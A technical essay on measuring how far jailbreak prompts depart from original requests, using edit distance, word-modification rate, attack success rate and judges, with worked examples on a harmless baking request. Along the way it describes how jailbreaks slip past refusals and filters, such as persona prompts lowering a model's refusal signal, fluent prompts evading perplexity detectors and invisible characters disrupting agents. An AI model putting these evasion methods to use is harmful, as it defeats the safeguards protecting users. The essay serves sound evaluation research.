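# Edit distance and word-modification rate as measures of change in jailbreak prompts

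## Why the size of a change to a prompt is measured

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, the units of text it takes as input. A token is usually shorter than a word (Mueller, 2026, *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*). A chat assistant uses such a model to generate its answers, one likely token after another. Developers train these assistants to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and a response that declines is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that draws a harmful answer out of the model despite this training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports that its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. Jailbreaks are becoming harder to find for some models. The expert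 time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Many jailbreaks start from a request that the model refuses when it is worded plainly. The attacker rewords this original request until the model answers, and the reworded text is called the adversarial prompt. Researchers measure how much the two texts differ by Levenshtein distance (edit distance for short), the smallest number of single-symbol edits that turns one into the other, or by word-modification rate, the share of words that changed. Attack papers cite these measures as evidence that a prompt barely differs from the original request, and some defences are claimed to withstand any change below a given size.

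*Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of how safety training fails, proposed two explanations for why a change of wording can matter. A model is trained to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can bring those aims into conflict. Safety training also covers fewer kinds of text than the general training before it, so a model may be able to answer an oddly worded request but fail to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this mismatch to the limited data of safety training, which leaves refusals tied to patterns in that data. If that is right, rewording a request without changing its meaning can be enough to avoid a refusal.

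### From original request to adversarial prompt

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the adversarial prompt as T(P), where P is the original request and T is any transformation of text. This definition doesn't limit how much T can change P. Applying T to a harmless request, such as "Tell me how to bake sourdough bread at home" (9 words, 43 characters), shows the main forms T takes.

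An attacker can edit a request in place, add to it, or rewrite it entirely. Changing "home" to "hone" substitutes one character. Adding " in plain English" to the end inserts 17 characters and leaves the original wording unchanged. The rewritten request "What is the method for making a naturally leavened loaf in my own kitchen?" asks for much the same thing as the original but shares no words with it.

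Well-known attacks change a prompt in different ways, as the notation in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) shows. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that uses the model's internals, keeps the original request and appends a string to it. PAIR replaces the request with a new text, which a second language model produces by rephrasing the request over several rounds. An edit count therefore reflects the length of the added string for GCG and the replacement of nearly the whole request for PAIR. It measures damage to the request itself only when the request is edited in place.

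### Attack success rate and the judge

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of original requests for which an attack obtains an answer that counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests for which an attack succeeded, not successful attempts. If an attack fails ninety-nine times on a request and succeeds once, that request can still count as a success.

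The judge that decides what counts as a successful jailbreak may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written criteria. Xu and colleagues give the judge the response and the original request but not the adversarial prompt, because its wording may have changed too much for the judge to match the response to the original intent.

The choice of judge can determine whether an attack counts as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a judge that checks only for the absence of refusal phrases, but in 4 (2.7%) according to a language model that also rates how specific and convincing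 the answer is. When the researchers read the selected responses from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 had translated the request back into English without refusing it or giving any help.

Which judge is more lenient depends on the attack. A trained classifier scored the translation attack at 62.7%, far above the language-model judge's figure. But it scored an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction at zero, while the language-model judge scored it at 37.3%. Nobody had independently validated the language-model judge in this setting, so its lower figures can't be used as a standard for correcting the others.

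Two judges can also agree on the definition and err differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, the expected ASR is 60% for the first and 46% for the second. They suspect a similar bias between attacks, because nonsense suffixes may provoke more confused, invented answers, which common judges mistake for successes. If so, the kind of change an attacker makes affects how accurately its success is measured.

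The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, this is 1% for a single attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for GCG. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response.

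Nguyen and colleagues tested an edit distance of zero. They sent each of the 50 original requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times, with the randomness of its answers left at the software's default. In the main benchmark, one attempt per request had produced no successes under any judge. With 100 attempts, the attack success rate reached 100% under the refusal-phrase judge, 80% under the classifier, 50% under the language-model judge and about 42% in an informal manual check. Anyone who reports that an attack succeeds on half of all requests with five edits should therefore also report the success rate for the same number of attempts with no edits.

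An attack's success rate (ASR) also varies with its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR against one model in nine configurations. The best configuration reached an ASR of 69%, and the average was 39.7%. Three configurations together succeeded on 88% of requests, because they worked on different ones. Reporting a single ASR with a single edit count leaves out these differences.

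### A budget borrowed from images

The practice of limiting the size of a change comes from attacks on image classifiers. A digital image is an array of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly so that the classifier's label changes but a person sees the same picture. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) expresses this limit as ‖x − x̂‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x̂ is the altered image, and the left side combines the differences between them into a single number. The budget ε can be arbitrarily small, and a small enough ε ensures both that a viewer notices nothing and that the picture still shows the same thing.

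Text has no threshold below which a change is invisible, because the smallest possible change is a whole symbol, which a reader can see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. In one of their examples, adding an "s" to "film" in a review that tells readers to skip a film changed a classifier's label from negative to positive.

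Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply the budget to text by replacing ε with a whole number k and allowing any text within Levenshtein distance k of the original. This works as a rule for comparing attacks, but k is not tied to appearance and meaning the way a small ε is. A line of Shakespeare that Morris and colleagues distort in several ways illustrates the problem. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" takes four substitutions and changes the sense. Their version with "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's" is nine edits from the original, and most readers could still recover the line, though all would notice that it had been altered.

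Jailbreaks fit the analogy with image attacks even less well. Boreiko and colleagues note that they range from gibberish suffixes to human-like persuasion, and that each group of researchers reports its own mix of measures. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that the field has moved to less clearly defined problems while even small bounded perturbations remain largely unsolved. A jailbreak also has to preserve what the request asks for, which is harder to define than the correct label that an image attack has to preserve.

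Researchers therefore use other scores alongside the edit count. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the geometric mean of 1/P over the tokens, where P is the probability the model assigns to each token given those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Semantic similarity is a model-based score of how close two texts are in meaning. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) computes it in a common way, by turning each text into a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

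### Stealth and faithfulness

Many papers report one of these scores as "stealth". Boreiko and colleagues list stealthiness, readability and human-likeness as other names for fluency, while *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) distinguishes natural wording from concealed intent. A stealth score is easier to interpret if the reader knows who or what is supposed to miss the attack.

An attacker may need to keep a human reader from noticing that a prompt was changed. Morris and colleagues use the term "non-suspicion" for the requirement that a text look unmodified. Whether it does depends on the setting, since a sentence that is ordinary in a small child's homework might look strange in an academic paper. They also describe a case where nobody needs to be deceived, in which people download an illegally shared PDF, know that someone altered it and do not care. Much the same is true when a person types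 a jailbreak into a chat window. Hiding the changes from people matters when somebody else will read the prompt, such as a moderator or the recipient of an email with instructions planted for an AI assistant.

An automatic filter responds to different features than a human reader does. The usual example is a filter that blocks prompts above some perplexity. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for testing models, uses perplexity to measure how stealthy a text attack is. An attack that scrambles text at character level scored 412, and the most fluent attack scored 4.2. The most fluent attack had an ASR of 25%, while another, with a perplexity of 17, reached 97.5%, so greater fluency did not always mean greater success. A low score also doesn't mean that a prompt is harmless. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts and found that a perplexity detector flagged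 none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 had succeeded. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can set off false alarms.

The third possible audience is the target model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and extracted two signals, one that tracks harmful content and one that tracks refusal. Among successful jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model an unrestricted persona left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal. PAIR's rewrites did the reverse, and requests in the form of code lowered both. In the persona case, the model answered even though the harm signal was high, so a jailbreak can succeed without hiding the harm from the model. The harm signal also came back during the answer, strongly for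 personas and PAIR and more weakly for code, but too late to stop the answer.

Faithfulness to the original request is a separate property, though papers often measure it with the same similarity scores. A prompt that has drifted into asking for something harmless may pass every filter but get an answer that is useless to the attacker. "Tell me how to buy sourdough bread at home" keeps eight of the nine words of the baking request and is three edits away from it, but asks for something different. *DARWIN* (2026) instructs its faithfulness judge to fail prompts that share only topics or keywords with the original, or that preserve only part of its intent. *The Art of the Jailbreak* scores similarity to the original separately from how openly harmful the new wording looks. An exact copy of the request, which is faithful but not stealthy, gets full marks for similarity and a penalty for overt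 harm.

An edit count is computed only from the text of the original prompt and the changed one. Whether a reader becomes suspicious of the changed prompt, whether a filter flags it, how strongly a model internally registers it as harmful, and whether it keeps the original intent all depend on something outside those two texts. It is therefore unclear which of these, if any, the count can stand in for.

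## Levenshtein distance and how it is computed

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 while working on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message damaged by noise. It has since become a standard tool for correcting spelling and comparing DNA sequences. Some authors use "edit distance" more broadly, for measures that allow other operations or weight them unequally. In studies of adversarial prompts, the term usually means Levenshtein distance, with each edit counted as 1.

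### The definition and the table

Let a and b be two texts, |a| and |b| their lengths, and a′ and b′ what remains of each after its first symbol. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define the distance d(a, b) by comparing the texts from the front:

- If one text is empty, d(a, b) is the length of the other.
- If the first symbols match, d(a, b) = d(a′, b′).
- If they differ, d(a, b) = 1 + min{d(a′, b′), d(a′, b), d(a, b′)}.

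The three options in the last line are a substitution, a deletion from *a*, and an insertion into *a*. For "bake" and "cakes", the first letters differ, so the distance is 1 plus the smallest of d("ake", "akes"), d("ake", "cakes") and d("bake", "akes"). The first is 1, because only the final "s" is left over. The other two are at least 1, because the texts in each pair differ, so the distance is 2.

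A program that directly follows this definition solves the same small problems again and again, so the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the texts. Dynamic programming solves each small problem once and stores the answer in a table. The usual method is called the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, although several researchers published it independently between 1968 and 1975. It works with the beginnings of the two texts instead of their remainders, which gives the same final number.

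Each cell in the table below shows the distance between the letters of "bake" down to that row and the letters of "cakes" up to that column. The dash stands for the empty text.

| | – | c | a | k | e | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **a** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **k** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **e** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

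The top row and left column need no calculation, since turning an empty text into one of length n takes n insertions. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion;
- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion;
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ and plus 0 if they match.

For the cell in row "b" and column "c", the options are 2, 2 and 1, so the cell holds 1. For the bottom right cell, the options are 4, 2 and 3, so the distance is 2. Tracing back from that cell through the cells that produced its value gives the edits: insert "s", keep "e", "k" and "a", and substitute "c" for "b".

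There may be more than one shortest sequence of edits between two words. Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, use the pair "align" and "assign", which are two edits apart. The "l" becomes an "s", and the extra "s" can be inserted on either side of it. The distance also doesn't record which edits an attacker actually made. If someone changes a letter ten times and then restores it, the distance stays the same.

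The table has (|a| + 1) × (|b| + 1) cells, and filling each one takes a fixed amount of work. Time and memory therefore grow with the product of the two lengths, which Chauve and Zhang write as O(|U||V|) for words U and V. Comparing two texts as long as the 43-character baking request takes 1,936 cells. Comparing the request with a 3,000-character prompt takes 132,044, which a computer fills in a fraction of a second. To compute only the distance, a program can keep just two rows in memory at a time. To check only whether the distance is at most k, it can also skip every cell more than k places from the diagonal, because reaching such a cell takes more than k insertions or deletions.

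### Why the distance is a metric

Levenshtein distance is a metric in the mathematical sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only for identical texts. It is the same in both directions, because insertions and deletions undo each other and a substitution can be reversed. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), because editing a into b and then b into c is one way to turn a into c, and the shortest way can't be longer.

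When an attack changes a prompt in several steps, the triangle inequality limits the distance between the original and final text to the sum of the distances covered in each step. In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) asked three language models to alter hateful posts until a classifier no longer flagged them. In one condition, they limited each step to 10 changes and allowed up to 50 steps. The successful final texts averaged 14 to 16 edits from the originals, depending on the model. A limit of 10 per step guarantees only that the total is at most 10 times the number of steps, so it isn't a perturbation budget of 10 for the whole attack.

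The lengths of the two texts also bound the distance. An insertion or deletion changes the length by one and a substitution does not change it, so the distance is at least the difference between the lengths. It is at most the length of the longer text, since one can always substitute every symbol of the shorter text and insert or delete the rest.

### Characters, tokens and words

The algorithm works on any sequence of symbols, and a symbol can be a character, a token or a word. This choice can change which of two modified prompts counts as further from the original. Replacing "sourdough" with "rye" in the baking request takes eight character edits but only one word edit, while the misspelled version "Tel me hw to bake sourdugh bread at hone" is four character edits and four word edits from the original.

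A single character edit can also count as more than one word edit. Inserting a space into "home" to make "ho me" is one character edit but two word edits, because it replaces one word and inserts another.

Token distance depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens for a particular model. If a tokenizer keeps "home" whole but splits "hone" into "h" and "one", changing "home" to "hone" takes two token edits, a substitution and an insertion. With a tokenizer that keeps both words whole, the same change takes one substitution. Token distances computed with different tokenizers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same pair of prompts.

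Papers don't always make the unit clear. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, use a score based on Levenshtein distance to compare jailbreak templates, the reusable texts into which an attacker inserts a request. They describe the score as reflecting character- or token-level editing, so the description doesn't specify which of the two they counted.

Even "character" needs a definition, because a computer can store characters that a screen doesn't display. In *Out of Sight*, Wang (2026) inserts such characters into web content to disrupt AI agents' summaries of it. One example contains 391 of them, so its distance from the original is 391 if the program compares the stored text and zero if it compares the displayed text.

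### Hamming distance, swaps and other variants

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It allows only substitutions, so it is undefined for "bake" and "cakes", which differ in length. For texts of equal length, it is never smaller than Levenshtein distance and can be much larger. Deleting the "T" from the baking request and adding a full stop at the end produces a text that still has 43 characters and is two Levenshtein edits from the original. The Hamming distance is 42, because every remaining character has moved one place to the left and the only position that still matches is in the double "l" of "Tell".

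The difference matters for defences. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that a common technique for proving that a classifier withstands small changes assumes inputs of fixed length, so methods built on it could handle replacements of characters or words, but not insertions or deletions.

A version named after Frederick Damerau adds a fourth edit, the swap of two neighbouring symbols. The choice of version matters for attacks that imitate typing errors. One of the attacks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare changed "force" to "ofrce", which takes two edits under Levenshtein distance and one under Damerau's version. Switching to Damerau's version could halve the reported distance of an attack that made only such swaps.

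A simple way to allow swaps is to add another option when filling in the table. If the two prefixes being compared end in the same two letters but in reverse order, the cell may also take the value two rows up and two columns to the left, plus 1. This shortcut doesn't allow further edits to swapped letters, so it violates the triangle inequality. Changing "ca" to "ac" takes one swap and changing "ac" to "abc" takes one insertion, but the shortcut gives a distance of 3 from "ca" to "abc". The full version of Damerau's distance gives 2 and is still a metric, but it needs a more complicated algorithm.

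In coding theory, "Levenshtein distance" can have other meanings. *On the size distribution of the fixed-length Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022) defines it as the smallest number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one word into another, without substitutions. Replacing a letter then takes two edits, so "bake" is three edits from "cakes". *Coding for Sequence Reconstruction for Single Edits* (Cai, Kiah and colleagues, 2020) uses the name for the smallest number of symbols that one must delete from each of two equally long words to make them identical. That number is 1 for the paper's example of 0101 and 1010, while the ordinary Levenshtein distance is 2 and the Hamming distance is 4.

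### Normalised distances

Five edits can make a short request unrecognizable but may hardly be noticed in a page of text. Researchers therefore often divide the distance by a length, but they don't all use the same length.

Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text, d/max(|a|, |b|), gives a number between 0 and 1, because the distance can't exceed that length. Wang uses this form, with a minimum of 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when both texts are empty. Kim and colleagues subtract this ratio from 1 to get a similarity score.

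Dividing the distance by the length of the original, d/|a|, measures the edits relative to the text the attacker started from. Prompts derived from the same original keep the same order, since every distance is divided by the same number. The ratio has no upper limit. Adding 100 characters to the 43-character baking request gives 100/43, or about 2.3, but it would be odd to call this a 230% change when the full request is still there.

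Struppek and colleagues use the ratio 1 − d/(|a| + |b|), in which higher values mean greater similarity. For two texts of equal length n, the distance d is at most n and the denominator is 2n, so the ratio is at least 0.5, even if the texts share no characters. If the lengths differ, the ratio can be lower, and its minimum is the shorter length divided by the sum of the two lengths.

This makes the ratio easy to misread. Between texts of equal length, a ratio of 86% means that the edits amount to 28% of the characters, not 14%. Struppek and colleagues treat ratios of 80% and above as a sign of small changes, but at equal length a ratio of 80% allows edits to 40% of the text. With no limit on changes, one of their models, OpenChat 3.5, averaged 49.60%. An average below 50% is possible only if some outputs differed in length from the originals, which fits their observation that this model sometimes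 rewrote whole sentences.

If d counts only insertions and deletions, two texts of length n with nothing in common are 2n edits apart, and the ratio falls to 0. Interpreting a similarity ratio therefore requires knowing which distance and which length it uses.

Three altered versions of the baking request show how much the choice matters:

- **Added:** the original followed by " in plain English", with 60 characters.
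- **Shortened:** "Tell me how to bake sourdough", with 29 characters.
- **Respelled:** "T311 m3 h0w t0 b4k3 s0urd0ugh br34d 4t h0m3", with 43 characters.

| Version | Distance | Divided by original | Divided by longer text | Ratio 1 − d/(\|a\| + \|b\|) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 17 | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.835 |
| Shortened | 14 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.806 |
| Respelled | 15 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.826 |

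The version with added words has changed most and the shortened version least, whether measured by plain distance or by distance divided by the original's length. Dividing by the length of the longer text ranks the respelled version as most changed and the version with added words as least changed, because the added words increase the denominator as well as the distance. The ratio ranks the shortened version as most changed, because deleting words reduces the sum of the lengths.

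Average distance and average ratio can also rank two models differently in published results. With the limit of 10 changes per step, Struppek and colleagues report an average distance of 14.30 for OpenChat and 16.21 for Mixtral, so Mixtral changed the posts more by that measure. The average ratios are 86.27% for OpenChat and 86.39% for Mixtral, which makes OpenChat's changes very slightly larger. This difference in ratios is far too small to support a conclusion, because individual results varied by about 20 percentage points around each average. The averages also cover only successful attempts, and each model succeeded on a different number of posts.

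Normalising can also break the triangle inequality, which the plain distance satisfies. This is true whether the distance is divided by the length of the longer text or by the sum of the two lengths. For example, "ab" and "aba" are one edit apart, as are "aba" and "ba", so dividing by the longer length gives 1/3 for each pair. But "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart and have two letters each, so their normalised distance is 1, which is more than 1/3 + 1/3. An argument that bounds the total change by adding up small steps therefore works for the plain distance but can fail for the normalised one.

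### The set of texts within k edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues write the set of texts within a perturbation budget of k edits as S_k(S, Γ) = {S′ : d(S, S′) ≤ k}, where S is the original text and Γ is the alphabet of characters the attacker may use. Chauve and Zhang call this set the neighbourhood of a word, and coding theorists call it a ball. A model is k-robust at S if it gives the same output for every text in the set, and some defences try to prove this.

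To see how large the set can be for one edit, we can put an empty slot before, between and after the characters of a text of length |S|. This gives 2|S| + 1 places, counting both characters and slots. We then write any character of the alphabet or a blank into one place. Writing a character into an empty slot is an insertion, writing one over another is a substitution, and writing a blank over a character is a deletion. The baking request has 87 places. The 95 printable characters of basic English text, including the space, plus the blank give 96 options for each place, so there are 87 × 96 = 8,352 combinations.

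That number is an upper bound, because different combinations can produce the same text. In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo". Counting each kind of edit separately gives the exact number of different texts:

- **Substitutions:** each of 43 characters can become any of 94 others, which gives 4,042 texts.
- **Insertions:** there are 44 slots and 95 characters, or 4,180 combinations. Inserting a copy of a character just before or just after it gives the same text, which removes 43 duplicates and leaves 4,137.
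- **Deletions:** there are 43 characters to delete, but the two in the double "l" give the same result, which leaves 42 texts.

The set contains 8,222 texts, including the original, so the bound is only 130 too high. Most of that excess comes from the 87 combinations that leave the original unchanged, such as writing a blank into an empty slot.

The number of different results from deleting one character depends on how often characters repeat, so the set of results can differ in size between two texts of the same length. Deleting one letter from "bake" gives four different results, but deleting one from "aaaa" gives only one. Counting is easier with substitutions alone, because the number of results depends only on the text's length and the alphabet. This is partly why *On the size distribution of the fixed-length Levenshtein balls with radius one* calls finding the size of such sets a challenging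 problem, even for the restricted case it studies.

For larger budgets, Abad Rocamora and colleagues give general bounds for an alphabet of more than one character:

(|Γ|^(k+1) − 1)/(|Γ| − 1) ≤ |S_k(S, Γ)| ≤ (|Γ| + 1)^k × (2(|S| + k) − 1)^k

The lower bound counts only the texts made by adding at most k characters to the front. The upper bound repeats the slot construction k times, each time using the maximum text length the budget allows. For the baking request and 95 characters, the bounds are as follows.

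| Edits allowed (k) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 8,352 |
| 2 | 9,121 | 72,999,936 |
| 3 | 866,496 | 666,711,392,256 |

The bounds are far apart, but even the lower one grows exponentially in k, by a factor of about 95 with each edit. The upper bound grows by a factor of about 9,000 because every text in the set has thousands of neighbours. It also counts most combinations of edits more than once. For example, it counts changing "home" and then "bread" separately from changing them in the opposite order, although both give the same text.

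The true size of the set for two edits is also in the millions. There are 903 ways to choose two of the 43 characters and 94 × 94 ways to replace them, so substitutions alone give 7,978,908 texts. At one query per second, an attacker could try every text within one edit in about 2.3 hours, but the texts with two substitutions would take another 92 days. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that checking the whole set is infeasible, and their attack instead picks the most effective single edit it finds at each step.

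The size of the set also depends on the alphabet. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, in their experiments on text classifiers, used only characters that occur in the dataset under attack. This gave 55 characters for a dataset of film reviews and 233 for one of questions and answers. For a text of 43 characters and one edit, the upper bound on the size of the set is 4,872 with the smaller alphabet and 20,358 with the larger. Two papers with the same limit of k edits may therefore test models against very different numbers of texts.

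Chauve and Zhang prove a smaller bound, (2s − 1)^k × w^k/k!, for a text of length w and an alphabet of s characters. Dividing by k!, the number of orders in which one can make k edits, reduces the repeated counting. But the bound applies to the condensed neighbourhood, which leaves out any text that begins with a shorter text already in the set. For the baking request and one edit, the bound is 8,127, which is less than the 8,222 texts in the full set. It does not limit what an attacker can send, because an attacker can add characters at the end.

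### Why added text dominates the distance

If an attacker adds m characters to a request and changes nothing else, the distance is exactly m. Inserting the characters takes m edits, and no shorter sequence of edits would work because the lengths differ by m. The position and content of the added text don't affect the distance. Putting the sentence "You are a patient baker." and a space before a baking request gives a distance of 25, as would adding 25 random letters.

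Adding a 1,000-character preamble therefore puts the prompt 1,000 edits from the original, although the request itself is intact. The rewrite "What is the method for making a naturally leavened loaf in my own kitchen?" has 74 characters, so it can't be more than 74 edits away. By plain distance, adding the preamble is at least 13 times as large a change as the rewrite, which keeps none of the request's words.

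Normalising doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the distance for the 1,000-character preamble by the length of the longer text gives 1,000/1,043, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The similarity ratio of Struppek and colleagues is 0.08. Both scores would usually suggest that almost nothing of the original is left, although the whole request is still there. Some real attacks place thousands of characters around a request. Kim and colleagues describe fixed templates, which are long texts with a single slot into which the attacker copies the request unchanged.

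A small change to the algorithm makes it ignore the text around the request. The request runs down the side of the table and the prompt along the top, and the top row is filled with zeros instead of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so text before the request adds nothing to the distance. The result is the smallest number in the bottom row instead of the number in the right-hand corner, so text after the request adds nothing either. This gives the distance between the request and the passage of the prompt closest to it, which is 0 if the prompt contains the whole request unchanged. Chauve and Zhang describe this kind of search, for near-copies of a short sequence inside a long one, as central to many applications in bioinformatics.

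Reporting this number alongside the ordinary distance would separate changes to the request from the length of the surrounding text. It would work less well for the templates that Kim and colleagues propose, in which a language model spreads the content of the request over several parts of the text, so that no single passage resembles it. Their similarity score compares each template before and after the request was worked in, so a higher score means that more of the template's wording survived. The average rose from 0.56 to 0.76 as they refined their instructions to the model. The score doesn't measure how much the request changed. To check whether the request had survived, they separately had a language model try to pick the right one from a list of 22.

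## Word-modification rate and its counting rules

Word-modification rate is the number of changed words divided by the total number of words. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for running attacks on text classifiers, defines it as the percentage of modified words in the altered text compared with the original. Misspelling "sourdough" as "sourdugh" in the baking request changes one word of nine, so the rate is 1/9, or about 11%.

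This definition is enough if the attacker only swaps words one for one. If the attacker adds, removes or moves words, the researcher must also decide how to pair the words of the two texts, whether an added or removed word counts as a change, and which text's length to divide by. Papers often don't state these choices, and the same prompt can have a rate of 0% or 222% depending on them.

### Pairing the words

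The simplest method compares the first word with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, write it as

Pert(X, X′) = (1/L) × Σ 1(wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′),

where L is the number of words and the term in the sum is 1 if the words at position i differ and 0 if they match. This is Hamming distance with words as symbols, divided by the length. It works for their attack, which only replaces words with near-synonyms, but it breaks down when words move. "At home tell me how to bake sourdough bread" makes the same request as the original with the same nine words (ignoring capitals), but none of them is in its old position, so the rate is 100%.

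Word-level edit distance handles the move better. Moving "at home" to the front takes two deletions and two insertions, which gives 4/9, or 44%.

A third method finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. TextFlint, a toolkit for testing how well language models handle altered text, divides the length of this series by the number of words in the original. This gives the share of the original that was kept, although the code calls the numerator "num_words_diff". In the reordered request, seven of the nine words stay in order, so 22% count as lost.

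One can also ignore order and compare the two sets of words. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) lists the Jaccard coefficient among its measures. This is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of items in at least one of them. It equals 1, meaning no change, both for the reordered request and for the request in reverse, "home at bread sourdough bake to how me tell", which a reader would struggle to follow. Position matching and word-level edit distance both give 89% for the reversed request, because only "bake", in the middle, keeps its place.

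TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, alone contains several of these rules. One function matches positions, another computes word-level edit distance, and a third returns a ratio for texts with equal numbers of words. As written, the third function checks only whether the two word lists differ, so it returns 1/9 for a nine-word text whether one word has changed or all nine.

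### Added words and the denominator

An attacker might put these twenty words before the unchanged nine-word baking request: "You are a patient baker who has taught beginners for many years and who likes to explain each step clearly." If we count only words lost from the original, the rate is 0%. If we also count insertions, the rate is 20/9, or 222%, using the original's length as the denominator, and 20/29, or 69%, using the length of the longer text.

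The 222% figure follows the formula for word error rate, the standard score for speech recognition. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* presents this score as an important use of edit distance. BenchmarkSTT, a tool for testing speech recognisers, defines it as insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. In speech recognition, a score above 100% makes sense because a recogniser can make more errors than the reference has words.

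Position matching gives 100% for the same prompt, because it pairs the nine words of the request with the first nine words of the preamble. If the twenty words follow the request instead, the rate falls to 0%. TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints* count changes this way, stopping at the end of the shorter text. With a 15% limit, this check would reject the preamble but accept text of any length after the request, including the strings that GCG appends.

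The table shows each rule's score for six altered versions of the baking request. Position matching divides by the length of the shorter text. "Original words lost" is 1 minus TextFlint's ratio, and "word sets" is 1 minus the Jaccard coefficient.

| Change to the request | Position matching | Word edits ÷ original | Word edits ÷ longer text | Original words lost | Word sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
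| One misspelt word | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Twenty words before | 100% | 222% | 69% | 0% | 67% |
| Twenty words after | 0% | 222% | 69% | 0% | 67% |
| "at home" removed | 0% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| "at home" moved to the front | 100% | 44% | 44% | 22% | 0% |
| Word order reversed | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0% |

The rules give the most similar results for the misspelling. Comparing sets gives 20% because "sourdugh" replaces "sourdough", so eight of the ten distinct words appear in both versions.

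### What counts as a word

The rate also depends on how a program splits text into words. According to its documentation, TextAttack's splitter lowercases text and removes all characters except letters and digits. Under that rule, "BREAD!" and "bread" are the same word, so an attack that changed only capitals and punctuation would have a rate of zero.

Some papers use a similar name for a different measure. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) defines modification rate as the percentage of modified tokens. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on AI systems that review scientific papers, labels its modification rate as character-level. It reports 7.6% and 13.6% for two attacks that replace words and more than 130% for one that rewrites whole sentences. If the rate is based on edits, a figure above 100% means the denominator isn't the length of the longer of the original and modified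 texts.

A token-based rate can also be high when a reader would notice little change. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) found that look-alike letters and invisible spaces changed many of the tokens used by the language model Falcon, while the text still looked similar.

### From synonym attacks to the 15% rule

The measure comes from research on attacks in which these problems hardly appear. The 2019 survey describes the number of changes as a simple measure used in some of the work it reviewed. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published a series of attacks that made classifiers mislabel a text by replacing some of its words with synonyms. TextFooler, one of the best known, ranks words by their importance to the classifier's answer and replaces the most important first. When each replacement is a single word, the text keeps its length and word order, so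 position matching gives the expected count.

Zeng and colleagues ran 15 attacks on film-review sentences, using BERT, an early language model, as the classifier. They reported word-modification rate beside Levenshtein distance, but left the rate blank for attacks that rewrite sentences or alter only characters.

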